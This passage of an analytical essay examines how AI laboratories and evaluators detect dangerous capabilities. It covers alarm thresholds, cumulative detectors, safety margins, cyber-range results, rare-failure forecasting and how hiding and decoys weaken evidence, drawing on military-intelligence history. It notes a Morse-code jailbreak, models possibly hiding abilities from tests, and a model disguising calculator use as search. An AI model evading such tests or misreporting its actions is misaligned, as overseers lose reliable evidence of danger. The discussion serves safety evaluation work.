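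The objection also confuses the size of the catastrophe with *L*, which is only the loss that the measure avoids. If a month's delay would prevent 1 in 10,000 of the catastrophes it is meant to stop, *L* is at most a ten-thousandth of the full loss. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to releases. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind considers the added risk from releasing its own likely to be low. This can be correct for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' releases to justify relaxing its standards. The review of the 12 companies warned that standards could weaken collectively.

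Needless measures can be catastrophic too. If Soviet leaders had launched a first strike in 1983 because of the KGB's signs, they would have started the nuclear war they feared. Even if an American attack had been coming, striking first would have avoided only part of the damage, so *C* would have been larger than *L* and the threshold above 50 percent. Even if a precaution has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster as bad as the one it prevents, the threshold cannot be much below 0.1 percent, however terrible that disaster would be.

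The objection is strongest for measures that are cheap, safe and easy to undo, because their thresholds should be very low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A measure that expires unless renewed is less likely to become entrenched, so it makes sense to adopt it on weaker evidence.

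### Adding up evidence over time

So far we have assumed that the laboratory judges each model once. A system that monitors how people use a model collects new evidence every week. The danger may begin at any time, such as when a criminal group works out how to get round the safeguards. Waiting longer to raise the alarm provides more evidence, but it also gives the group more time to use the model.

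In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page published a method for this kind of problem in factory inspection. His cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds the logarithm of each week's likelihood ratio to a running total. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, as analysts do for independent signs. The logarithm is positive for ratios above 1 and negative for ratios below 1, so the total rises with evidence of danger and falls with evidence of safety. The detector resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and sounds an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold.

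| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood ratio | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

With a threshold of 2, the alarm sounds in week 6. The strongest single week had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which would rarely justify an alarm on its own.

The reset prevents a long quiet period from delaying detection of a new danger. Without it, 100 safe weeks averaging −0.5 would bring the total to −50. Once the danger began, evidence averaging 0.5 a week would take another 100 weeks to bring the total back to zero.

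A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. To limit false alarms to about one in 1,000 periods, the threshold must be about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. After the danger begins, the total rises on average by the strength of the evidence per period. If that strength is 0.5, which corresponds to a typical likelihood ratio of about 1.65, the alarm takes about 14 periods (6.9 / 0.5) to trigger. If it is 0.05, a typical ratio of 1.05, the alarm takes about 138 periods.

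| Average time between false alarms | Delay with evidence of 0.5 per period | Delay with evidence of 0.05 per period |
|---|---|---|
| 100 periods | 9 periods | 92 periods |
| 1,000 periods | 14 periods | 138 periods |
| 10,000 periods | 18 periods | 184 periods |

These delays are approximate, but Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no detector with the same false alarm rate can have a much shorter worst-case delay.

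Better evidence helps more than a lower threshold. Doubling the strength of the evidence halves the delay. Lowering the threshold enough to halve the delay would raise the false alarm rate from one every 1,000 periods to about one every 32.

Running many detectors makes the problem worse. A company that watches 1,000 groups of users, each with its own detector, would get about one false alarm a week if each detector gave one every 1,000 weeks. To cut this rate to one every 1,000 weeks, the company would have to double each detector's threshold. Detection would then take about 28 weeks with the stronger evidence and more than five years with the weaker.

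### How much margin a warning needs

An alarm set at the dangerous level of capability sounds only after the danger has begun. To gain lead time, developers have to set it at a lower level that a model is likely to pass on the way to the dangerous one. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin, which has to cover any improvement in the model between tests and while developers prepare safeguards.

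The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that leading models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months.

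Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and needs another three months to prepare safeguards. A model could score just below the alarm threshold at one test and improve for nine months before the safeguards were ready. If models became dangerous once they could complete 40-hour tasks, the developer would need to set the alarm at about 18 hours under the November estimate, but at about 11 hours under the February one.

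Even the February estimate was soon out of date. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster trend or were exceptions. Both models were also close to the limit of what the test could measure. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI had only a few human timings for those tasks, so its estimates are least certain at the level of capability where an early alarm would most depend on them.

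### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's policy is designed to provide this kind of margin. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run its "early warning evaluations" often enough to be warned before a model reached a dangerous level. If a model reached an evaluation threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests.

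The current framework, version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. Version 3.1 also adds *tracked capability levels* for significant but less than severe harm. These cover a model's ability to evade oversight and weapons such as biological ones, but not cyberattacks.

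Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" to signal that a model may be near a critical level. When a model crosses one, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans will focus on stronger security and safeguards against misuse. The company's framework does not list which models have crossed which thresholds, so it does not show how close any model is to a critical level.

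The framework also gives no size for the margin. Its glossary places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. A small margin can work if tests are frequent and safeguards are ready to switch on, but the framework guarantees neither. The company commits to a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, so the time between tests depends on the release schedule, though it may test more often if progress speeds up. It may also wait until a model reaches the critical level to decide on specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate what later models will need. Waiting is understandable, but it lengthens the preparation time that the margin has to cover.

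Google DeepMind can also respond to an alert by moving the threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the test turns out to be easier than the dangerous task it represents. But a company under pressure to release could also do it to dismiss an inconvenient alert. Outsiders could more easily tell the two cases apart if the company published both the old and new thresholds and its reasons for the change. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

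### From a small network to a hardened one

AISI's cyber tests show how large a safety margin would have had to be in 2026. The tests involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they do not show whether Google DeepMind's thresholds worked.

| AISI's report | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | 3 of 10 |
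| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (previously unsolved) | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened) | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Tests on The Last Ones, a network that takes 32 steps to attack, could have given an early warning because they measured partial progress. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Opus 4.6 would have triggered an alert set at half the steps, before any model had finished the attack.

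The May results show that a margin has to cover new versions of the same model as well as new releases. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but AISI reached the same conclusion. A developer also cannot assume that a model will gain hacking abilities only if it is trained for them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees these abilities emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

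Zero Energy gave much less notice. The success rate went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent with GPT-6 Astra, so an alarm based on complete success could not have sounded before a model mastered the network. Tests with several levels of difficulty showed a more gradual change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra on its hard challenges, and from 14 to 63 percent on its easy ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. The hard challenges would have given a warning one model earlier only if the alert threshold had been 17 percent or lower, which few people would have chosen without knowing the later results.

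The range had also taken five months to build, slightly longer than the February estimate of the doubling time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that a model solved it "the first time we used it". A test that a model passes on first use can show that the model has reached a level, but it gives no early warning. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year and that progress still exceeded them.

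The margin also depends on how much computing a test allows. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, or small units of text, on each task in the suite it uses for its trend, so that it can compare results over time. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, which an attacker could easily afford. A developer that sets an alert threshold using tightly limited tests therefore needs a larger margin.

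It is less clear how close Zero Energy is to a real danger. Besides the disabled safeguards, the missing defenders and the faulty router setting, the testers had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the network had none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

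The safeguards on public versions of the models matter less once anyone can download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards. In July, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh put the current gap at four to six months and expects open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027. Astra came out in September 2026, so a gap of that size would mean comparable open models arrive between January and March 2027, five to seven months after OpenAI's first warning about Astra but only one to four months after AISI published its results. They could arrive later, because AISI cautioned that its July comparison did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps.

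A few months is enough to remove unneeded systems from the internet or introduce stronger logins, two of the measures Haigh recommended. Replacing old systems that nobody can patch may take longer, so an organisation that waits for the first comparable open model could act too late. These measures also protect against human attackers, which increases *L* and makes them worth taking at a lower probability of an AI attack.

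## What it means when tests and monitors find nothing

Most tests and monitors raise no alarm most of the time. How reassuring this is depends on how likely an alarm would have been if the danger were present.

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model can help make a biological weapon, and its test for this ability never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous. A test that catches half of them leaves 50 dangerous models among the 950 with clean results, so a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 5 percent. A test that catches only a tenth leaves 90 among 990, or about 9 percent. Because there are no false alarms, the likelihood ratio of a clean result in Bayes' rule is the share of dangerous models that the test misses.

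If a model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous capability, three clean results from independent tests that would each catch it half the time lower that chance to 1.4 percent. But repeating a test helps only if the second run could catch what the first one missed. Song and colleagues mention an AI system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release, and a thousand more test questions in plain English would not have revealed it. Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that tests were "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability.

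Medical researchers have the same problem with drug trials that report no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

### The rule of three

Even a thorough test can miss a rare harm. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability is at most about 3/*n*. The statistician Hanley explained this rule in 1983, and Eypasch (1995) repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were claiming a perfect safety record for keyhole operations.

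If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. For small *p*, that happens when *n* × *p* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true probability were higher than the bound, a clean record would have been less than 5 percent likely.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

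For an AI system, the bound can allow a great deal of harm once many people use it.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Harms at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be zero. But if it is 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 uses would find no harm 99 percent of the time, and a million uses would cause about ten harms.

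The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use, and even small differences can matter a lot. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They then had another model reword the question in 25 ways, without trying to trick Phi-4. One of the new versions had a 19 percent chance of producing a harmful answer. Even a long clean record on the original wording would be weak evidence of how the model responds when users phrase the question differently.

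### Better tests or more of them

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates when a clean result is strong evidence, using the example of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives harmful answers either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of the time, and none of the 520 prompts produces one, the odds that the higher rate is the true one fall about fourteenfold. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result lowers the odds by only about a quarter. Benchmarks of this size can therefore test for common harms but not for rare ones.

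Kaur also finds that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. If the riskier model gave harmful answers 1 percent of the time, it would give about five in 520 prompts, and the safer model would give two or three. Seeing only one would therefore suggest that the model being tested is the safer one.

For rare harms, improving the test helps more than lengthening it. If a team of skilled attackers can break 90 percent of dangerous models but only 10 percent of safe ones, a single failure cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all without harm, to provide the same reassurance if dangerous models caused harm on 0.1 percent of prompts and safe ones on 0.05 percent. The attackers' success rate must also be much lower on safe models than on dangerous ones. If they could break 90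 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of safe ones, five failures would provide less reassurance than one failure by the first team. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three uses only the fact that no harm occurred. Researchers can learn more by measuring how close each query came to causing harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used this idea to predict from a few hundred queries how a model would behave over tens of thousands.

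A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer to a particular query its *elicitation probability*. They measure it for every query in a small test set, then extrapolate the trend in the ten highest values to a larger number of queries. The method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

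Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many queries, the magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
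|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see no harmful answers. But among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 60 times it is tried.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they predicted from 900 queries to 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Theirs were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten riskiest. The average error was 1.7 orders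 of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes little computation, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the researchers predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts, and were right 75 percent of the time. They also got good results for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does.

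The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test set, far short of the billions of queries that companies handle every day. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new uses for new models, so the trend may not hold.

### Later methods

Angell and colleagues directly measured small probabilities that a model will give a harmful answer, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the change. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. This technique, called importance sampling, requires access to the model's parameters,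 and the researchers tested it only on fairly small open models.

Testing a model once on each harmful request can greatly underestimate how many it will answer harmfully if asked repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once.

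In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours without access to a model's parameters. They split a rare event into steps, such as producing an unusually long answer and then an even longer one, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Three steps with a probability of 10 percent each give an overall probability of 0.1 percent, which is much easier to estimate this way than by waiting for the whole event. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. They generated the prompts from random numbers, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not show how often real users would see the behaviour.

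OpenAI has tried the opposite approach, using realistic queries but with little ability to detect rare events. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They predicted how often the new model would misbehave and checked the predictions after its release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

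Some predictions were much worse. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, which are the changes a warning system most needs to detect.

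OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. No current method both uses realistic queries and reliably detects failures this rare.

### How far testing lags behind

A clean result also goes out of date as developers release stronger models. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how far evaluators' knowledge falls behind.

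The theory places all dangers on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the examples, and orders the tests by the level of danger each can detect. It assumes no false alarms, so an AI system whose true level is 6 may trigger any test up to level 6 but none above it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. This is a lower bound, since the system may be more dangerous than that.

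The *test sensitivity*, *r*, is the rate of detection per unit of the scale. Suppose a system has passed a danger threshold, and call the distance between the threshold and its true level the excess. Divide the excess into many thin slices, each with its own test. A slice of width *w* has a chance of about *r* × *w* of giving a detection, so the chance that every slice misses is (1 − *r* × *w*) multiplied by itself excess/*w* times. As the slices become thinner, this approaches a simple formula:

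chance of missing the crossing = exp(−*r* × excess)

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. If sensitivity varies along the scale, *r* × excess becomes the area under the graph of *r* between the threshold and the true level.

| Excess above the threshold | Chance of a miss, *r* = 2 | Chance of a miss, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 78% |
| 1 | 14% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 47% |
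| 2 | 2% | 37% |

With *r* = 2, systems exceed the threshold by an average of 1/*r*, or half a unit, before a test reveals that they have crossed it. If danger rises by one unit a year, the average *detection lag*, the delay between a capability's arrival and its discovery, is six months. Estimates of danger are also too low by an average of about half a unit, an error that Bova and colleagues call bias. When the true level is 5, the average estimate is 4.5.

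The 5 percent entry in the table is another form of the rule of three. If evaluators have detected nothing above level 5, they can be 95 percent confident that the true level is at most 5 + 3/*r*, which is 6.5 when *r* = 2. A company that knew *r* could use 3/*r* to help set its safety margin.

### Where to put the tests

The formula also shows what happens when evaluators test some levels of danger better than others. This table uses the sensitivities from Bova and colleagues' examples and a danger threshold of 5.

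| Sensitivity of the tests | Average estimate at true level 5 | Chance of a miss at true level 6 | Chance of a miss at true level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 4.5 | 14% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 throughout | 3.2 | 61% | 8% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 4.5 | 14% | 9% |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | 1.1 | 90% | 0.03% |

In the third row, evaluators track the danger well until they run out of good tests. If a system gets past level 6 undetected, they will probably not notice for a long time. In the last row, they have prepared only for extreme dangers. They will eventually detect that a system has crossed the threshold, but a system at the threshold looks almost harmless to them.

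The average detection lag can fall even as evaluators miss more crossings. When Bova and colleagues reduced the sensitivity of the weaker tests from 0.5 to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never detecting the crossing rose from just under 10 percent to 40 percent. Yet the average lag fell from 1.5 to 1.27, because it includes only detected crossings. Anyone who reports a detection lag should therefore also estimate how many crossings were missed.

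Uncertainty about progress makes it harder to decide what level of danger to test for. Evaluators who test just above their latest estimate start from a figure that is already too low, so their errors can accumulate. They may also miss a point where danger starts to rise much faster. But if they spend their whole budget on tests for a distant threshold, they may not see danger approaching it, and governments could cut their funding because the tests find nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They also advise starting early, because evaluators who start late must build more tests in less time and know less about the trend.

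Competition between developers can make a lack of warning signs especially misleading. In one of Bova and colleagues' simulations, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as they race to release products. The early tests keep estimates of the danger accurate until AI systems become too capable for those tests to measure, and the error jumps just after the systems pass the danger threshold. Until then, the record suggests that evaluators understand the danger well. The simulation assumes that competition reduces spending on tests, so it shows what such cuts would do but is not evidence that companies are making them.

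### More than one kind of danger

The weakest assumption in this theory is that all dangers fit on one scale. A system may be very good at cyberattacks and poor at biology, and a test of one skill provides little evidence about the other. Suppose sensitivity is 3.5 for cyberattacks and 0.5 for biological weapons. The average of 2 suggests a 14 percent chance of missing a system one unit above the threshold, but if the system exceeds the threshold in biology, the chance is 61 percent. Evaluators should therefore estimate sensitivity separately for each kind of danger, and report a lack of warning signs in biology as evidence about biology only.

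Measuring each skill on a separate scale would still miss dangerous combinations of moderate skills. Bova and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest extending their work to several related measures.

The formula also treats each test as an independent chance of detection. If evaluators give a system poor tools or too little computing time, all their tests may miss a dangerous capability for the same reason, and adding more tests will help much less than the formula predicts.

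Nobody has yet measured *r* for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues considered published evaluations of scheming and software skills but could not convert the results into a sensitivity. A laboratory could roughly estimate *r* by testing older models, whose abilities are now well understood, with only the methods available when those models were new, and counting how many of the known abilities the tests find. The estimate would probably be too high for newer models if they are better at hiding their abilities.

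## Signs that an adversary can hide or fake

Most of the calculations so far assume that nobody interferes with the evidence. If an adversary can hide or fake a sign, its value as evidence depends partly on how much the adversary would have to spend or give up to do so.

### Signals and indices

The American political scientist Robert Jervis examined this problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, credits him with distinguishing *signals*, which an actor can easily send whatever its intentions, from *indices*, which are too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is. A promise of peace is a signal, because a government planning a war can make one as easily as any other government. Moving an army and its fuel to a border is closer to an index. The KGB was looking for indices when it looked for preparations that even a secret decision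 to attack would require.

Observers trust indices because they are hard to manipulate, but that trust gives an adversary a reason to try. An index stays reliable only while an adversary would gain too little from the deception to justify the effort of faking it.

Some animal displays are reliable because they are too demanding for weak animals. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary* reserves the word "index" for displays that depend physically on a trait such as body size, strength or age. A high score on a hacking test is an index in this sense, because a model can't break into a well-defended network without the skill, unless it has seen the answers. A low score is much less reliable, because a skilled model can fail if its testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

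### What hiding and decoys do to the evidence

A sign that appears in 90 percent of dangerous cases and 1 percent of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 90. If an adversary hides four fifths of the true signs, the sign appears in only 18 percent of dangerous cases and the ratio falls to 18. The adversary can also produce *decoys*, false signs meant to mislead or exhaust the watchers. If decoys raise the rate in harmless cases to 10 percent, the ratio falls further, to 1.8.

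The table shows the effect when 10 percent of cases are dangerous.

| | Ratio of the sign | Chance of danger if it appears | Chance of danger if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 90 | 91% | 1.1% |
| Four fifths of true signs hidden | 18 | 67% | 8.4% |
| Hiding and decoys | 1.8 | 17% | 9.2% |

The absence of the sign lowers the estimated chance of danger from 10 percent to about 1 percent if no one interferes, but hardly changes it if an adversary uses hiding and decoys. An analyst unaware of the interference would still report 91 percent when the sign appears and 1 percent when it does not, and both estimates would be badly wrong.

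Hiding is the main reason a missing sign becomes weaker evidence of safety, and decoys are the main reason an observed sign becomes weaker evidence of danger. If the adversary used only decoys, the sign's likelihood ratio would fall from 90 to 9, but the absence of the sign would still lower the chance of danger to 1.2 percent.

Decoys also take more work when the danger is rare. If 100 of 100,000 models are dangerous, the adversary in this example would have to hide 72 true signs but produce nearly 9,000 false ones. Few adversaries could fake troop movements on that scale, but many could fake text messages or network traffic.

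### How often deception has worked

Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, analysed 168 battles in 17 wars between 1914 and 1968. The printed version of *Deception*, a 1972 lecture to American military planners by Davis and Grabo, opens with a summary of his results. Of 50 battles in which the attacker achieved intense surprise, 17 went far better than the attacker had planned and one ended in the attacker's defeat. Of 50 battles without surprise, one went much better than planned and 30 ended in defeat. With surprise, attackers suffered on average one casualty for every 15 they inflicted, compared with one for every 1.7 without it.

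Keeping preparations secret was rarely enough to achieve surprise. Whaley could attribute only 4 of 61 strategic surprises and at most 7 of 54 tactical ones to secrecy. Deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82 percent of the strategic surprises and 57 percent of the tactical ones.

The 82 percent figure is the share of surprises that involved deception, so it does not show how often deception achieved surprise. If commanders had also used deception in 82 percent of the attacks that surprised nobody, the figure would not be evidence that deception works. Whaley did make a comparison and estimated that planned deception made surprise eight times as likely. But his sample may exaggerate the effect. A commander whose trick failed may have called off the attack, leaving no battle to count, and historians may be less likely to hear of a plan that fooled nobody. Armies with time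 to prepare an elaborate deception probably had other advantages too.

Whaley also found, as Grabo reports, that a small set of tricks was enough to achieve surprise repeatedly and that even skilled deceivers fell for simple ones. Knowing that a trick exists therefore gives limited protection against it.

### Why analysts neglect it

Grabo thought deception was among the least studied aspects of warning, mainly because it is rare. Many analysts never encounter a serious case. Governments also guard their deception plans more closely than the rest of an operation, often long after it ends, so there are few cases to learn from.

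Training did not fill the gap. When Davis and Grabo spoke in 1972, the Pentagon's library catalogue had no entry for "Warning" or "Deception". Major warning crises occurred years apart and in different regions, and analysts who worked on one seldom learned from those who had worked on another.

Deception is rare partly by choice, because a deceiver has to be believed. For years, the Soviet Union had announced its large military exercises in Europe, and each time an exercise of some kind had taken place. In the summer of 1968 it announced several more to cover its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts reported these exercises as real, and some reviews written after the invasion still did. A long record of accurate statements is therefore weak evidence that a source is telling the truth when it has the most to gain from lying.

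Deceivers also mislead their own people. The Japanese navy's war plan of 5 November 1941 fully and accurately described the coming attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia, but left out Pearl Harbor. Commanders passed on that part of the plan only by word of mouth. A spy who stole the document would have been misled even though it was authentic. Similarly, an employee of an AI company could give an honest account of a model's tests without knowing about the ones that mattered.

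Grabo advised analysts to expect deception whenever the stakes are high and forces are mobilising, and to treat the discovery of a deception as a warning in itself, since few governments deceive without a reason. She told them to separate the few facts they could rely on from everything of doubtful origin. She also told them to keep watching the adversary's military hardware, because a growing number of tanks at the border is better evidence than talk of peace.

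Taken too far, this suspicion can make any evidence look threatening. The Stasi found even an unchanged routine suspicious, since it might be a disguise. Grabo's rule about hardware is a partial safeguard because it allows some evidence, such as tanks leaving, to reduce the analyst's concern.

### The Yom Kippur War

In 1973, Israel depended on early warning more than most countries. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, reservists made up 80 percent of its army, which needed at least two days to call them up and move them to the front. Military intelligence had promised in writing that it would probably give five or six days' notice.

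Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Its president, Anwar Sadat, threatened war so often that the CIA (2012) later said he had "cried wolf" for two years. He had called 1971 the "year of decision", but it passed without a major decision. Egyptian and Syrian forces also held regular manoeuvres near the Israeli lines. In the CIA's view, it was reasonable to see the moves of autumn 1973 as a continuation of this pattern.

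In the spring of 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Israel's military leaders prepared, and the country called up some of its reserves, which is expensive because it takes people away from their jobs. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. May passed without an attack.

The signs returned in the autumn. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan secretly flew to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join in. Egypt began a large exercise at the Suez Canal on 1 October. According to an account excerpted on Hypothesis, a website where readers annotate texts, Israeli aerial photographs of the Syrian front showed that the number of tanks near the line had risen from 250 to 850 since May, and anti-aircraft missile batteries from 2 to 31. Aryeh Shalev, Zeira's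 deputy, explained the Egyptian buildup as an exercise. He reminded Meir that military intelligence had been right in May, and again judged the risk of war to be low.

On 5 October the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, approved the highest state of alert for the regular army and the air force but did not call up the reserves. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996) attributes the decision not to call them up partly to a promise from the head of military intelligence that he would give at least 48 hours' warning. An official inquiry later found no basis for such a guarantee. Egypt and Syria attacked at two o'clock the next afternoon, only hours after Israeli intelligence had become sure that they would. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian ones.

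Manoeuvres are nearly worthless as a warning sign if an army holds them every autumn and would also hold them as cover for an attack, because their likelihood ratio is then close to 1. Israeli analysts were therefore right to give the exercise little weight, but the 600 additional Syrian tanks were a different sign and needed a separate explanation.

#### Did the alarm in May cause the hesitation in October?

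Historians dispute what happened in May, which casts doubt on the familiar explanation that Israel had paid for a false alarm then and did not want to pay for another. According to *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), most people in Israel and the West believe that Egypt and Syria were about to attack and that Israel's measures deterred them. If they are right, the warning was correct, and it was a mistake to count Zeira's forecast as a success merely because no war followed.

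The article itself rejects that belief. It uses records of government and general staff meetings to argue that Israeli leaders never thought war was imminent that spring, and that they called up the reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If this is right, the call-up was not a response to an alarm, so no one can have learned from its cost to ignore alarms.

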